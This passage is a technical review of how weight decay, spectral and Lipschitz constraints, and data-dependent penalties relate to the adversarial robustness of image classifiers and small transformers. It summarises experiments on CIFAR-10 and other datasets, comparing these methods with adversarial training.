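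*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) tested a wider range of decay coefficients, from 0.000001 to 0.01, on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. Two attacks, neither with access to the network's weights, perturbed 1,000 test images within an L∞ radius of 8/255. Square Attack, a query attack, randomly changes square patches of the image and uses the network's output scores to decide which changes to keep. It was allowed 500 queries per image. The other, a transfer attack, used adversarial examples built on ten other networks trained with default settings.

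Under the query attack, more decay helped a little. Most of the sweep tested ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, and the plotted results are averages over ensemble sizes. When every member trained on the full training set, accuracy under attack stayed between 36% and 42% as decay rose about 8,000-fold, and clean accuracy fell by at most 5 points. When the members split the training data, accuracy under attack ranged from 32% to 46%, but clean accuracy also varied, from 76% to 90%.

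Under the transfer attack, accuracy was higher with less decay. Full-data ensembles reached about 27%, and split-data ensembles reached 65% at a coefficient of 0.000002, with clean accuracy of 77%. Zimmer and Karame explain both trends by smoothness. Decay gives a smoother function, which takes a larger perturbation to fool directly, but its gradients also resemble those of the attacker's surrogate networks more closely, so examples transfer better. The second effect depends on how the attacker trains the surrogates, and an attacker who suspected that the target had little decay could train them the same way.

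The size of the effect is clearer next to adversarial training, in their results for a single ResNet-18:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings, decay 0.0005 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Best combination of learning rate, decay, momentum and batch size | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Searching over all four settings at once gained only 4 points against the query attack, while adversarial training gained 42 with almost the same clean accuracy as the tuned network. The attack also used only 500 queries. Xuan and colleagues' conventionally trained ResNet-50 misclassified every test image under 20 steps of PGD at the same radius.

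Work from 2025 and 2026 seems to include no comparable sweep of decay on normally trained modern networks under PGD or a stronger attack with full access to the weights. This black-box study is still the closest evidence, so some unusually high setting might do better than the theory suggests. The query results make that unlikely for ResNet-18, because Square Attack is weaker than a good white-box attack and should have been less effective if decay had moved the boundary far from the images.

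### Smoothness and distance to the boundary

Two other papers give weight decay some credit for making deep networks smoother. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) studies explanation maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. The simplest map is the gradient of the winning class's score with respect to the pixels. An attacker can change such a map drastically without changing the prediction. The score's curvature, meaning how fast its gradient varies from one input to the next, limits how large the change can be.

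"Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks" bounds the curvature of a fully connected network with smooth activations by a sum of products of the layers' Frobenius norms. If a network has five layers with the same norm F, the terms of this sum scale as F⁶ up to F¹⁰, so halving every norm reduces the bound at least 64-fold. The paper also reports experiments on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, in which Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.5% and 2.5% of the input range was added to the test images. The noise changed the network's explanation maps, which show how much each pixel matters to the output, less when the network was trained with weight decay. Smoother activation functions and a direct penalty on curvature also helped, and combining all three helped most.

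Steady explanations are compatible with a boundary right next to the data. The gradient map of a linear model is the same for every input, so no perturbation can change it, and yet the fast gradient sign method fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier on 99% of digits. A formula that Zimmer and Karame take from earlier work shows how little curvature alone can do. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, σ the largest curvature of the loss, and c the amount by which the loss must rise before the prediction changes. Then the smallest successful perturbation δ satisfies

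‖δ‖ ≥ c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³

With c = 1, ‖g‖ = 5 and σ = 2, the guaranteed distance is 0.168. Removing the curvature raises it only to 0.2, the distance for a linear function with the same slope. A much larger guaranteed distance requires a smaller ratio of slope to margin, and a steady explanation map is no evidence that a network has one.

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) studies local complexity, a measure of how densely a ReLU network's linear pieces are packed around the data. In several settings, including CIFAR-10, local complexity fell late in training while robustness to adversarial examples improved. In a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units trained on part of MNIST, it fell earlier with stronger weight decay.

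The two findings together are not enough to conclude that weight decay makes networks robust by reducing the number of linear pieces. Each finding is a correlation, and the experiment on decay used a shallow network on digits. A function with a single linear piece has the lowest possible complexity, and it can still be easy to attack.

### How much of the gain is underfitting?

Heavy weight decay can reduce the accuracy lost to an attack simply by making the network worse. In the extreme, it shrinks every weight to zero, and a ten-class network with a constant output is 10% accurate with or without an attack. If a network takes larger distortions to fool, or its accuracy falls more slowly as distortions grow, that is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the network stays accurate on clean inputs.

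Heavy weight decay does help on handwritten digits. It lowered LeNet's test error, and the 2019 network of Galloway and colleagues gained 35 points of accuracy under attack while losing 0.6 points of clean accuracy. Underfitting can't explain these gains. But the dataset is easy, and the attack in the second case was weak, with a radius about an eighth of the one in Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout experiments.

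On CIFAR-10, the underfitting comes partly from the architecture. Galloway and colleagues gave the first layer of their network 32 filters instead of 64, because this was roughly the largest network they could keep from memorizing training images. It has about 185,000 parameters, 0.4% as many as a WideResNet. Weight decay improved this network, but its small size had already made it less accurate on clean images than a WideResNet. In the ResNet-18 sweep, accuracy under the query attack varied by about 6 points, with a loss of up to 5 points of clean accuracy, which is a poor trade.

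The linear models in the 2013 table had a useful middle range of weight decay, strong enough to raise the distortion by 61% while lowering accuracy by only two points. Deep networks may not have such a range. The ten-layer linear network discussed earlier did not, and the stalled maxout network seems similar, although a single run with decay on one layer's weights is weak evidence for a general rule.

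## Do robust networks have small weights?

If small weights made deep networks robust, networks trained to be robust should end up with small weights. Adversarial training can either shrink a linear model's weights or let them grow, so the linear theory does not predict whether this happens. In the deep networks that researchers have compared, adversarial training produced larger weights than ordinary training. Yet stronger weight decay makes adversarially trained networks more robust, sometimes by several points.

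### Weight norms after adversarial training

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, trained VGG image classifiers with 11 to 19 layers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Most of the networks had a weight decay coefficient of 0.0005. For adversarial training, they used 20-step PGD at an L∞ radius of 8/255. They then multiplied the Frobenius norms of each network's layers, a product that bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. In all eight comparisons, across four depths and two datasets, the adversarially trained network had a larger product than the normally trained one.

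Xiao and colleagues report that stronger weight decay did not remove the difference. When they raised the coefficient from 0.001 to 0.009 under adversarial training, the smallest product was 6.01 × 10¹², at a coefficient of 0.004, compared with 1.90 × 10¹² for standard training. This factor of 3.2 is an average difference of only 6% per layer in a 19-layer network, or 11% in an 11-layer network.

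The paper calls both numbers weight norms, but they are probably norm products divided by the output margin. The norm product fell steadily as decay increased, so it should be smallest at the strongest decay, not at 0.004. Adversarially trained networks also had smaller output margins, which raises the ratio even if the weights stay the same. The weights of the heavily decayed network may therefore have been no larger than those of the standard one. The finding is solid at the usual decay but uncertain at eight times that amount.

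Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks with small norms cannot fit the adversarial examples in the training set, so training has to move to larger weights. They present this as a hypothesis that needs larger experiments. An example with one input shows how this could happen. Suppose a training example at 0 has label +1 and another at 1 has label −1. The function 1 − 2·ReLU(x) gives both an output margin of 1, and its smallest sum of squared weights, not counting biases, is 4. If an attacker can move each input by up to 0.4, keeping that margin requires the output to be at least 1 up to x = 0.4 and at most −1 from x = 0.6. The function 1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.4) does this, but its smallest sum of squared weights is 20.

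Both functions cross zero at 0.5, so they are equally robust. The larger norm comes entirely from also requiring a full output margin on the perturbed inputs. A robust boundary can also require a larger norm by itself. On Vardi and colleagues' perpendicular inputs, the robust network needed a sum of squared weights of 222, while the smallest network that fit the data needed 2.8.

The linear theory is consistent with this. The VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified only 0.02% of perturbed training images, and adversarial training lets a linear model's weights grow when the model fits its perturbed examples this well.

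*Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that adversarial training shrinks weights faster than L2 regularization does. But it validates its theory only for the initial stages of training, while Xiao and colleagues measured networks after 200 epochs. Weights could shrink at first and grow later, once the network has to fit the hardest perturbed examples.

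### What a weight norm bounds

Xiao and colleagues measured weight norms because of a theorem about the robust generalization gap, the difference between a network's loss under attack on new data and on training data. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the outputs of a class of functions can match random signs, and a class with low complexity cannot memorize much. The adversarial version uses each example's worst-case loss instead of its ordinary loss.

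For networks with l layers of width at most h, Xiao and colleagues prove that this complexity is at most a constant times

(B + ε) · h · √(l log l) · M₁M₂⋯M_l / √n

where B bounds the size of the inputs, M_j bounds the Frobenius norm of layer j, and n is the number of training examples. They also prove that on some datasets the complexity is at least a constant times (B + ε) · M₁M₂⋯M_l / √n, so the product of norms is unavoidable in a bound of this kind.

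The proof has to compare networks with slightly different weights, which is difficult because each network has its own worst-case inputs. Suppose network 1 has the higher worst-case loss on some example, and reaches it at the input x₁. Network 2's loss at x₁ is at most its own worst-case loss, so the gap between the two worst-case losses is at most the gap between the two networks' losses at x₁. The usual layer-by-layer argument for ordinary inputs then applies.

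The bound is far too large to predict the gap directly. It exceeds 10⁹ for the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, while a gap in error rates cannot exceed 1. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and use the theorem only to suggest which quantities should rise and fall with the gap.

A bound on the gap also does not limit the error itself. The results for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 show the difference:

| Training | Test images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
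|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 points |
| Standard | Under attack | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 points |
| Adversarial | Under attack | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |

The standard network misclassifies every attacked image, in both training and testing, so it has no robust generalization gap for weight decay to narrow. The adversarially trained network has almost perfect robust accuracy on its training images but 41% on new ones, a large gap that a method that reduces memorization could narrow.

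Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in the clean gap from 10 to 26 points to the larger weights of the adversarially trained network. This inference is weak because the two networks differ in much more than their norms. The paper's better evidence comes from changing only the weight decay, where adversarially trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 networks had smaller norm products and smaller robust generalization gaps with decay than without it.

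In the sweep, the gap between training and test error was smallest at weight decay coefficients of about 0.003 to 0.007, not counting the run that failed, but the networks were already fitting the training data worse. At 0.006 and above, they misclassified more than 5% of the perturbed training images. At 0.009, training failed completely, and the gap closed because the error was 90% on both training and test images, the same as guessing among ten classes.

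### Robust overfitting

In ordinary image classification, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off as a network fits its training set. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images often peaks and then falls, while the loss on perturbed training images continues to improve. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, 2022) calls this robust overfitting, a term from a 2020 paper by Rice, Wong and Kolter.

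Xiao and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 networks in Mądry and colleagues' original work reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on training images and less than half that on test images. Methods from 2020 and 2021 narrowed the gap, with about 80% on training images and 60% on test images. Early stopping, additional or synthetic images, stronger data augmentation and averaging the weights over training all reduce this robust overfitting.

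Ghiasi and colleagues tested how weight decay affects robust overfitting. They trained a 28-layer wide residual network (WideResNet-28-10) on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD for 200 epochs, and measured its robust accuracy on held-out images after every epoch. With weak decay, robust accuracy rose and then fell. With strong decay, it didn't fall, but the network could not fit the training data well and its robust accuracy was lower overall. Even the network trained with the best fixed coefficient they tried, 0.00089, overfitted.

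Training for longer makes the problem worse. Ghiasi and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with different numbers of epochs, choosing the best fixed coefficient each time and keeping the best checkpoint from each run. The table also includes results for their adaptive method. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, at an L∞ radius of 8/255.

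| Epochs | Robust accuracy, best fixed decay | Robust accuracy, adaptive decay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.0% | 49.5% | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 46.6% | 51.2% | 4.6 points |
| 200 | 45.7% | 50.0% | 4.3 points |
| 300 | 44.5% | 48.8% | 4.3 points |

With fixed decay, six times as much training lowered robust accuracy by 3.5 points, even though the coefficient was tuned and the best checkpoint was used. Adaptive decay added little in the shorter run, where there was less time to overfit. Results on CIFAR-100 are similar, with adaptive decay adding 1.3 points after 50 epochs and 4.2 after 200.

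### Adaptive weight decay

A large loss gradient can overwhelm ordinary weight decay, because the decay coefficient stays the same however strongly the loss pulls on the weights. Ghiasi and colleagues instead recompute the coefficient at every step, so that the decay keeps a constant size relative to the gradient:

λₜ = a · ‖∇L‖ / ‖w‖

w ← w − η(∇L + λₜw)

Here L is the loss on the perturbed training images, without the penalty, and a is a constant the user chooses, usually about 0.022. Each norm is taken over all the weights in the network at once. With a = 0.022, the pull towards zero, λₜw, is always 2.2% as long as the loss gradient. If the weight norm is 50 and the gradient norm is 1, the coefficient λₜ is 0.00044, and if the gradient becomes five times as large, so does the coefficient. In practice, the method smooths λₜ slightly, using 90% of the new value and 10% of the running average.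 This adds negligible computation because training already computes the gradient.

Ghiasi and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive weight decay on six datasets, and searched up to twice as many settings for fixed decay. They used a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes), and a ResNet-18 for the others. They trained all the networks with seven-step PGD. In each cell, the first number is for the best fixed decay and the second is for adaptive decay.

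| Dataset | Weight norm | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.6 → 7.1 | 84.3% → 87.1% | 45.2% → 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.3 → 13.4 | 60.2% → 61.4% | 22.5% → 27.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25.6 → 15.0 | 47.9% → 48.5% | 16.7% → 19.7% |
| SVHN | 102.1 → 5.4 | 92.0% → 93.0% | 44.2% → 47.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.4 → 9.1 | 84.0% → 85.4% | 78.7% → 79.2% |
| Flowers | 19.9 → 13.9 | 91.0% → 90.4% | 32.4% → 39.2% |

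Adaptive decay gave smaller weights and higher robust accuracy on every dataset, and clean accuracy also rose on five of the six. But the reduction in norm does not predict the gain in robust accuracy. On SVHN the norm fell by a factor of 19 and robust accuracy rose by 3 points, while on Flowers the norm fell by less than a third and robust accuracy rose by 7 points.

On CIFAR-100, ordinary weight decay with a better coefficient gives part of the gain from adaptive decay. Ghiasi and colleagues combined each with ASAM, an optimizer that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Raising the fixed coefficient from 0.0005 to 0.00281 increased robust accuracy from 22.6% to 26.4%, and adaptive decay reached 29.5%, so more than half of the improvement came from strengthening ordinary decay. They give 29.8% as the best published result at the time for the same architecture without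 extra data, from a method that used stronger augmentation, weight averaging and four times as many epochs.

The measured gain in robustness also depends on the attack. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, adaptive decay raised accuracy under 100 steps of PGD by about 8 points but accuracy under AutoAttack by only 4. Some of the gain against PGD therefore came from images for which AutoAttack could find adversarial examples that PGD missed.

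### Why adaptive decay helps

WideResNets use batch normalization, so the smaller norms in the table are not evidence of a lower Lipschitz constant. In normalized layers, weight decay mainly controls how much the weights change direction at each step. The balance between decay and norm growth gives a rough estimate of the adaptive rule's effect.

Assume that every layer is normalized and that the gradients are mostly noise. Ghiasi and colleagues use a momentum of μ = 0.9, which multiplies the long-run effect of each gradient by 1/(1 − μ), or 10. The weight norm then stops changing when

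η‖∇L‖² / (1 − μ) = 2λ‖w‖²

Substituting the adaptive rule for λ gives

λ = 2a²(1 − μ) / η

At the starting learning rate of 0.1, with a = 0.022, λ is about 0.00097, close to the best fixed coefficient of 0.00089 on CIFAR-10. But as the schedule lowers the learning rate to 0.01, λ rises to about 0.0097, nearly twice the largest fixed value tried. The product ηλ stays constant, so the weights keep turning by about the same angle at each step, whereas a fixed coefficient would let them settle.

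If this estimate is right, adaptive decay starts out about as strong as well-tuned ordinary decay and becomes much stronger late in training, when robust overfitting is usually worst. The estimate would also explain why the final norms are so small, since growth and decay balance at a smaller norm as the learning rate drops.

The training losses are consistent with adaptive decay reducing memorization. Ghiasi and colleagues report the training loss plus the fixed-decay penalty for both kinds of network, so subtracting the penalty gives the cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, the cross-entropy was about 0.01 with fixed decay and about 1.5 with adaptive decay. The fixed-decay network fitted its training set almost perfectly, while the adaptive one left much of it unfitted but did better on new images. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the cross-entropy was about 0.02 with fixed decay and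 0.06 with adaptive decay.

The ordinary penalty also achieves little in a normalized network. On CIFAR-10, training with fixed decay ended with a total objective of 0.58, of which the penalty was 0.56. The adaptive run reached 0.08 on the same objective, although it was not trained to minimize it. Training with fixed decay had therefore stopped far from the minimum, even though a normalized layer can reduce its penalty without changing any prediction.

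Adaptive decay also reduces memorization when there is no attacker. Ghiasi and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels and trained on clean inputs. Adaptive decay reached about 4 points higher test accuracy than a fixed decay that performed equally well on correct labels. In another run with the original labels, both methods reached 83.2% test accuracy, but adaptive decay fitted 95.3% of the training images and fixed decay fitted 98.6%. Many of the images that adaptive decay did not fit were mislabelled or ambiguous.

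### Decay preserves robustness that adversarial training creates

Ziyin and colleagues found that weight decay could stop an MNIST network from memorizing wrong labels without making it harder to attack. That network trained only on clean images, so memorizing less improved its accuracy on clean images. An adversarially trained network memorizes perturbed images, so memorizing less improves its accuracy under attack. The perturbed training images already push the decision boundary away from the data, so weight decay does not need to.

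If this account is right, decay should help most where the robust generalization gap is large. The results across perturbation sizes mostly fit this prediction. On CIFAR-10, adaptive decay improved robust accuracy by 0.5 points when Ghiasi and colleagues trained and tested at a radius of 2/255, 2.3 points at 4/255 and 4.9 points at 8/255. At 16/255 the gain fell to 3.7 points, perhaps because the network has more trouble fitting the training images when the attack is that strong.

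It also agrees with the roughly constant gain that Galloway and colleagues found in 2018 in their CIFAR-10 network, which was probably also trained on PGD examples.

The clearest check is a setting without robust overfitting. Ghiasi and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, using a faster method that reuses gradients. The network did not overfit with fixed weight decay, and adaptive decay performed only about as well.

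## Do other norm constraints work where weight decay fails?

Weight decay can preserve the robustness that adversarial training creates, but it rarely creates any in a deep network. Perhaps no penalty can replace training on attacked inputs, or perhaps weight decay penalizes the wrong quantity. It penalizes the Frobenius norm, which counts all of a matrix's singular values, although an attacker mainly exploits the largest. The Frobenius norm also doesn't measure how the network behaves near the data. Researchers have instead tried to control the spectral norm of each layer, the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and a norm of the function itself.

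### A norm on the function

In a linear model, the norm of the weights limits how fast the score can change. Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, extend this to deep networks by treating them as linear models on a fixed set of features. A feature map Φ sends each input to a vector, possibly with infinitely many entries, and the prediction is the inner product f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩. The space of such functions, a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, has its own norm, ‖f‖_H. Earlier work by two of the group had constructed a feature map whose space contains convolutional ReLU networks without biases, apart from a slight smoothing of the ReLU. This map never increases distances, so

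|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖_H · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖_H ≤ ‖f‖_H · ‖x − x′‖₂

The norm ‖f‖_H therefore plays the same role as ‖w‖₂ in a linear model. It depends only on the function f, so rescaling the layers without changing f doesn't change the norm.

Nobody can compute this norm for a real network, so Bietti and colleagues bound it from both sides. Let A be the largest value of f(x + δ) − f(x) over all inputs x and all perturbations δ of L2 length at most 1. Then

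A ≤ ‖f‖_H ≤ ω(s₁, …, s_L)

where s₁ to s_L are the spectral norms of the layers and ω is a function that increases in each of them. The lower bound holds because ‖f‖_H is the largest inner product of f with any vector of length at most 1, and Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x) is always such a vector. The largest gradient norm ‖∇f(x)‖₂ over all inputs is another lower bound, equal to A in theory. In practice, training can search only the examples in the current batch, so the two penalties behave differently.

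A constraint on the spectral norms forces ‖f‖_H down, but it may also rule out functions that were never sensitive to their inputs. An adversarial or gradient penalty removes the sensitivity that the search finds, but does not guarantee low sensitivity elsewhere. Adversarial training is in the second group, because its worst-case loss at radius ε is only a lower bound on the ordinary loss plus ε‖f‖_H.

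### Spectral norms without attacks

Bietti and colleagues compared the two kinds of control on VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs. They left out batch normalization so that it could not undo the limits on the weights. They attacked each network with 40 steps of PGD under an L2 limit, and varied the strength of each kind of control to plot clean accuracy against accuracy under attack.

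Controlling the spectral norms alone did not produce robust models. The methods that worked all measured sensitivity at the training images:

- PGD training did best where clean accuracy was high.
- A separate penalty on the largest output change helped more against large perturbations.
- A penalty on the gradient of the loss was preferable at low strengths, where it improved robustness and kept clean accuracy higher than PGD training did. It fell behind at high strengths, where a gradient no longer describes the loss across the whole perturbation radius.

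Adding a spectral constraint to PGD training improved robustness further. A tighter constraint helped against the strongest attacks (L2 radius of 1) but lowered clean accuracy, probably because the network could no longer fit the data well.

On small datasets, the spectral constraint improved accuracy on clean inputs much more than weight decay did, so it was not simply too weak to matter. The table gives results for VGG-11 trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and for a small convolutional network that detects related proteins from 100 sequences per task, scored from 0 to 1.

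| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Protein score |
|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 50.7% | 0.421 |
| Weight decay | 51.3% | 0.432 |
| Spectral norm constraint | 54.1% | 0.583 |
| PGD training | 51.3% | 0.488 |
| Gradient penalty on the function | 54.8% | 0.566 |
| Adversarial penalty | 51.4% | 0.577 |
| Adversarial penalty and spectral constraint | 54.0% | 0.631 |

So with little data these controls cost no clean accuracy at all. But better accuracy on clean inputs did not bring robustness with it.

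Bietti and colleagues also measured the two bounds on their full-data networks. As they made PGD training stronger, the largest output change on training images fell and the product of the spectral norms rose. Like Xiao and colleagues, they suggest that fitting the perturbed examples may require a more complex function. The two quantities stayed closer together with the separate adversarial and gradient penalties. They infer that PGD networks may be stable only near the training data, which was still enough for robustness on many test images. The rising product is weak evidence of instability elsewhere because such products are loose bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues computed tighter certified bounds for MNIST networks, and these fell under PGD training.

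Theory still gives a reason to want both bounds low. Bietti and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for any γ > 0, a classifier's test error under attack at radius ε is at most the share of training examples with an output margin below γ + 2ε‖f‖_H, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. If ‖f‖_H is large, or if nobody can estimate it, this error bound is useless even for a network that resists every known attack.

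### Weight decay under Muon

Weight decay can itself become a spectral constraint if the optimizer changes. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, study this with Muon, an optimizer that reshapes each update matrix so that its singular values are all about equal. The spectral norm of an update is then at most the learning rate η. Decay first multiplies the weight matrix W by (1 − ηλ), and the triangle inequality gives

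‖W_new‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W‖ + η

If ‖W‖ is at most 1/λ, the right-hand side is also at most 1/λ. A matrix whose norm starts below 1/λ therefore never exceeds it, whatever the learning rate. With λ = 0.1, the cap is 10. Newhouse and colleagues credit the observation to work by Pethick and colleagues from the same year.

AdamW, which combines Adam with a separate decay step, gives no such cap because it controls the size of each entry in an update, not the spectral norm. If every entry of a 256-by-256 matrix changes by either +η or −η, the spectral norm of the update can be anywhere from 16η, when its rows are orthogonal, to 256η, when it has rank one. Adam's updates are often concentrated in a few directions, which makes their spectral norm larger.

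Even under Muon, weight decay limits the spectral norm by shrinking every singular value by the same factor. If a matrix has singular values 4 and 1, decay strong enough to reduce the 4 to 2 also reduces the 1 to 0.5. Spectral normalization has the same effect because it divides the whole matrix by a constant. Newhouse and colleagues developed a method called spectral capping, which approximately clips the large singular values and leaves the small ones alone, so this matrix would end up with singular values of about 2 and 1.

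They trained about 1,600 small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text, varying the optimizer, the constraint and its strength. Muon gave lower loss and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW, including when weight decay was the only constraint. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Muon, those using spectral normalization or capping came within 1% of the accuracy of those using ordinary weight decay and had lower Lipschitz bounds.

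They then attacked two of the CIFAR-10 networks, both about 45% accurate on clean images. One, trained with AdamW and weight decay, had a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8. The other, trained with Muon and a cap of 3 on each layer, had a bound of 15.2. These bounds use a spectral norm rescaled for each layer's size. In ordinary Euclidean terms they are about 435 and 0.87. Over 2,000 test images, the Muon network lost accuracy more slowly as the L2 radius of the attack grew. Its average probability for the correct class started lower but declined more slowly.

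This experiment does not test the 1/λ cap, because the Muon network had no weight decay. Both the optimizer and the constraint changed, so either could have contributed. A low bound is also much easier to reach when the network does not have to fit the data well, and 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far below the 95% of an ordinary ResNet-18.

### The price in a transformer

The drawback of a low bound is clearest in Newhouse and colleagues' larger transformers, which have 145 million parameters and learn to predict the next token of internet text. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so they changed its scaling, removed the normalization layers, and replaced each residual connection with a weighted average of the block's input and output. In most of the runs below, they also limited the norm of every weight matrix.

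| Limit on each matrix | Method | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, standard architecture | None | None | 39.4% |
| 1 | Spectral normalization | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | Spectral capping | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 8 | Spectral normalization | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% |
| 16 | Spectral normalization | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The last network matched the baseline only after training on four times as many tokens. Its bound provides no useful guarantee, because an output margin of 10 would protect only against perturbations of up to about 10⁻²⁶³.

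The weights alone explain why the bound is so large. A fully connected block has two matrices, so at a limit of 16 its own bound is 16 × 16 / 1.13, or about 227, where 1.13 is a correction for the activation function. Each of the 24 residual connections gives its block a weight of 1/24. Each fully connected block therefore multiplies the running bound by 23/24 + 227/24, or about 10.4, and the 12 such blocks together contribute a factor of about 10¹². Most of the rest comes from attention. Its bound depends on the square of the largest activation the weights could produce, and that activation also grows about tenfold per block.

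The actual activations were far smaller than that. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the bounds may be loose. The constraints did help with training, since the same architecture diverged without them.

The bounds hurt the performance of small transformers much less. One with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next character of Shakespeare. Its loss of 1.29 was better than an existing baseline's 1.47, though that baseline may not have been well tuned. The attack experiment covered only the image classifiers, so it's unknown whether any of these bounds made a transformer harder to fool.

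### Sensitivity at the data

A global constraint has to hold at every possible input, including inputs that resemble no data. An ideal robust classifier is nearly constant around each class and changes sharply in the empty space between the classes, so a global constraint penalizes it for steepness that does no harm. The same problem arises for the robust network in Vardi and colleagues' example, whose slope is steepest far from the data.

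Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, instead penalize the slope at each training example. A ReLU network is linear in any region where the same neurons stay active, so within the region around x

f(x + δ) − f(x) = J(x)δ

where J(x) is the input-output Jacobian at x. If the attacker's limit is in the Lₚ norm and the L_q norm measures the change in the outputs, the largest change at radius ε is ε times the operator norm ‖J(x)‖ₚ,q. For p = q = 2 this is the Jacobian's largest singular value. For a linear model with one output, J is the weight vector at every input and the operator norm is the dual norm ‖w‖\*.

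They prove that a form of adversarial training is equivalent to adding this operator norm to the ordinary loss. The theorem has several conditions:

- The whole ball of radius ε around each example lies in one linear region of the network.
- The attack maximizes the L_q distance between the clean and perturbed outputs, with p and q each equal to 1, 2 or ∞.
- The attack's step size goes to infinity, so each step discards the previous perturbation and keeps only the current gradient direction.

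The proof compares PGD with the power method, the standard way to find the largest singular value of a matrix. The power method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix, then by its transpose, and normalizes the result. In a network, multiplying by J is a forward pass and multiplying by its transpose is a backward pass, so each iteration uses the same two passes as a PGD step. In the L2 case, the gradient of the attack's objective with respect to the outputs is Jδ divided by its length, which is also the vector the power method passes backwards. With an infinite step size, the projection puts the perturbation at distance ε in the new direction, and the two algorithms produce the same sequence of directions.

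Usual adversarial training differs from this version in that it computes the classification loss on the perturbed input, whereas the theorem covers a clean loss plus a separate term for the attack. Its attack also maximizes cross-entropy, which the theorem doesn't cover. The first difference matters even in linear models.

Roth and colleagues measured how far their trained networks departed from linearity. The Jacobian was a good approximation throughout the training radius for networks trained adversarially or with the paper's penalty, but ordinarily trained networks were much less linear. So both methods at least approximately produce the theorem's condition on linear regions, although that condition sounds unrealistic for a network with thousands of neurons.

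Their experiments used CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network and a WideResNet, attacked with ten steps of PGD. They set each penalty's strength so that clean accuracy matched that of the adversarially trained network. The data-dependent penalty gave the same robustness as adversarial training over a range of radii. Both methods reduced the singular values of the Jacobian at test images and enlarged the linear regions around the data but not elsewhere.

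A penalty on the spectral norms of the weight matrices had almost no effect on the Jacobian and gave little robustness. The networks had batch normalization, however, which makes this result less informative. Bietti and colleagues used networks without normalization, so their result is better evidence that spectral penalties on the layers are not enough for robustness.

The data-dependent penalty lowers clean accuracy as much as adversarial training does, from 95% to 86% for Zimmer and Karame's ResNet-18. It also needs about as much computation, since it runs several forward and backward passes for each example. The penalty can make a deep network robust, but only by doing nearly the same computation as the attack.

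### Cheaper searches

Roth and colleagues use the power method to explain why some defenses that need less computation protect poorly against multi-step attacks. Penalizing the input gradient, or training on one-step attacks, amounts to a single iteration of the method. Suppose the two largest singular values are 3 and 2.5, and the starting vector has equal components along both directions. One iteration multiplies the components by 9 and 6.25, so the second is still 69% as large as the first. After ten iterations it is 2.6% as large. A single iteration can therefore miss the direction in which the network is most sensitive, and leave the network sensitive in that direction. Roth and colleagues also expect a penalty on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm to work less well than one on its largest singular value, because it spreads the penalty over all the singular values.

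Random noise is cheaper still. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, train a network φ that turns images into short vectors, called embeddings, and a classifier then works on the embeddings. For each training image x they draw one neighbour y by adding Gaussian noise, and penalize

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²)

where L is the target for the Lipschitz constant. The reason for the target is a short theorem. If φ has Lipschitz constant L around an image, and the classifier keeps its prediction within distance r of the embedding, then the full model keeps its prediction within r/L of the image. A smaller L gives a larger distance only if r doesn't shrink with it, and Khan and colleagues note that it usually shrinks too.

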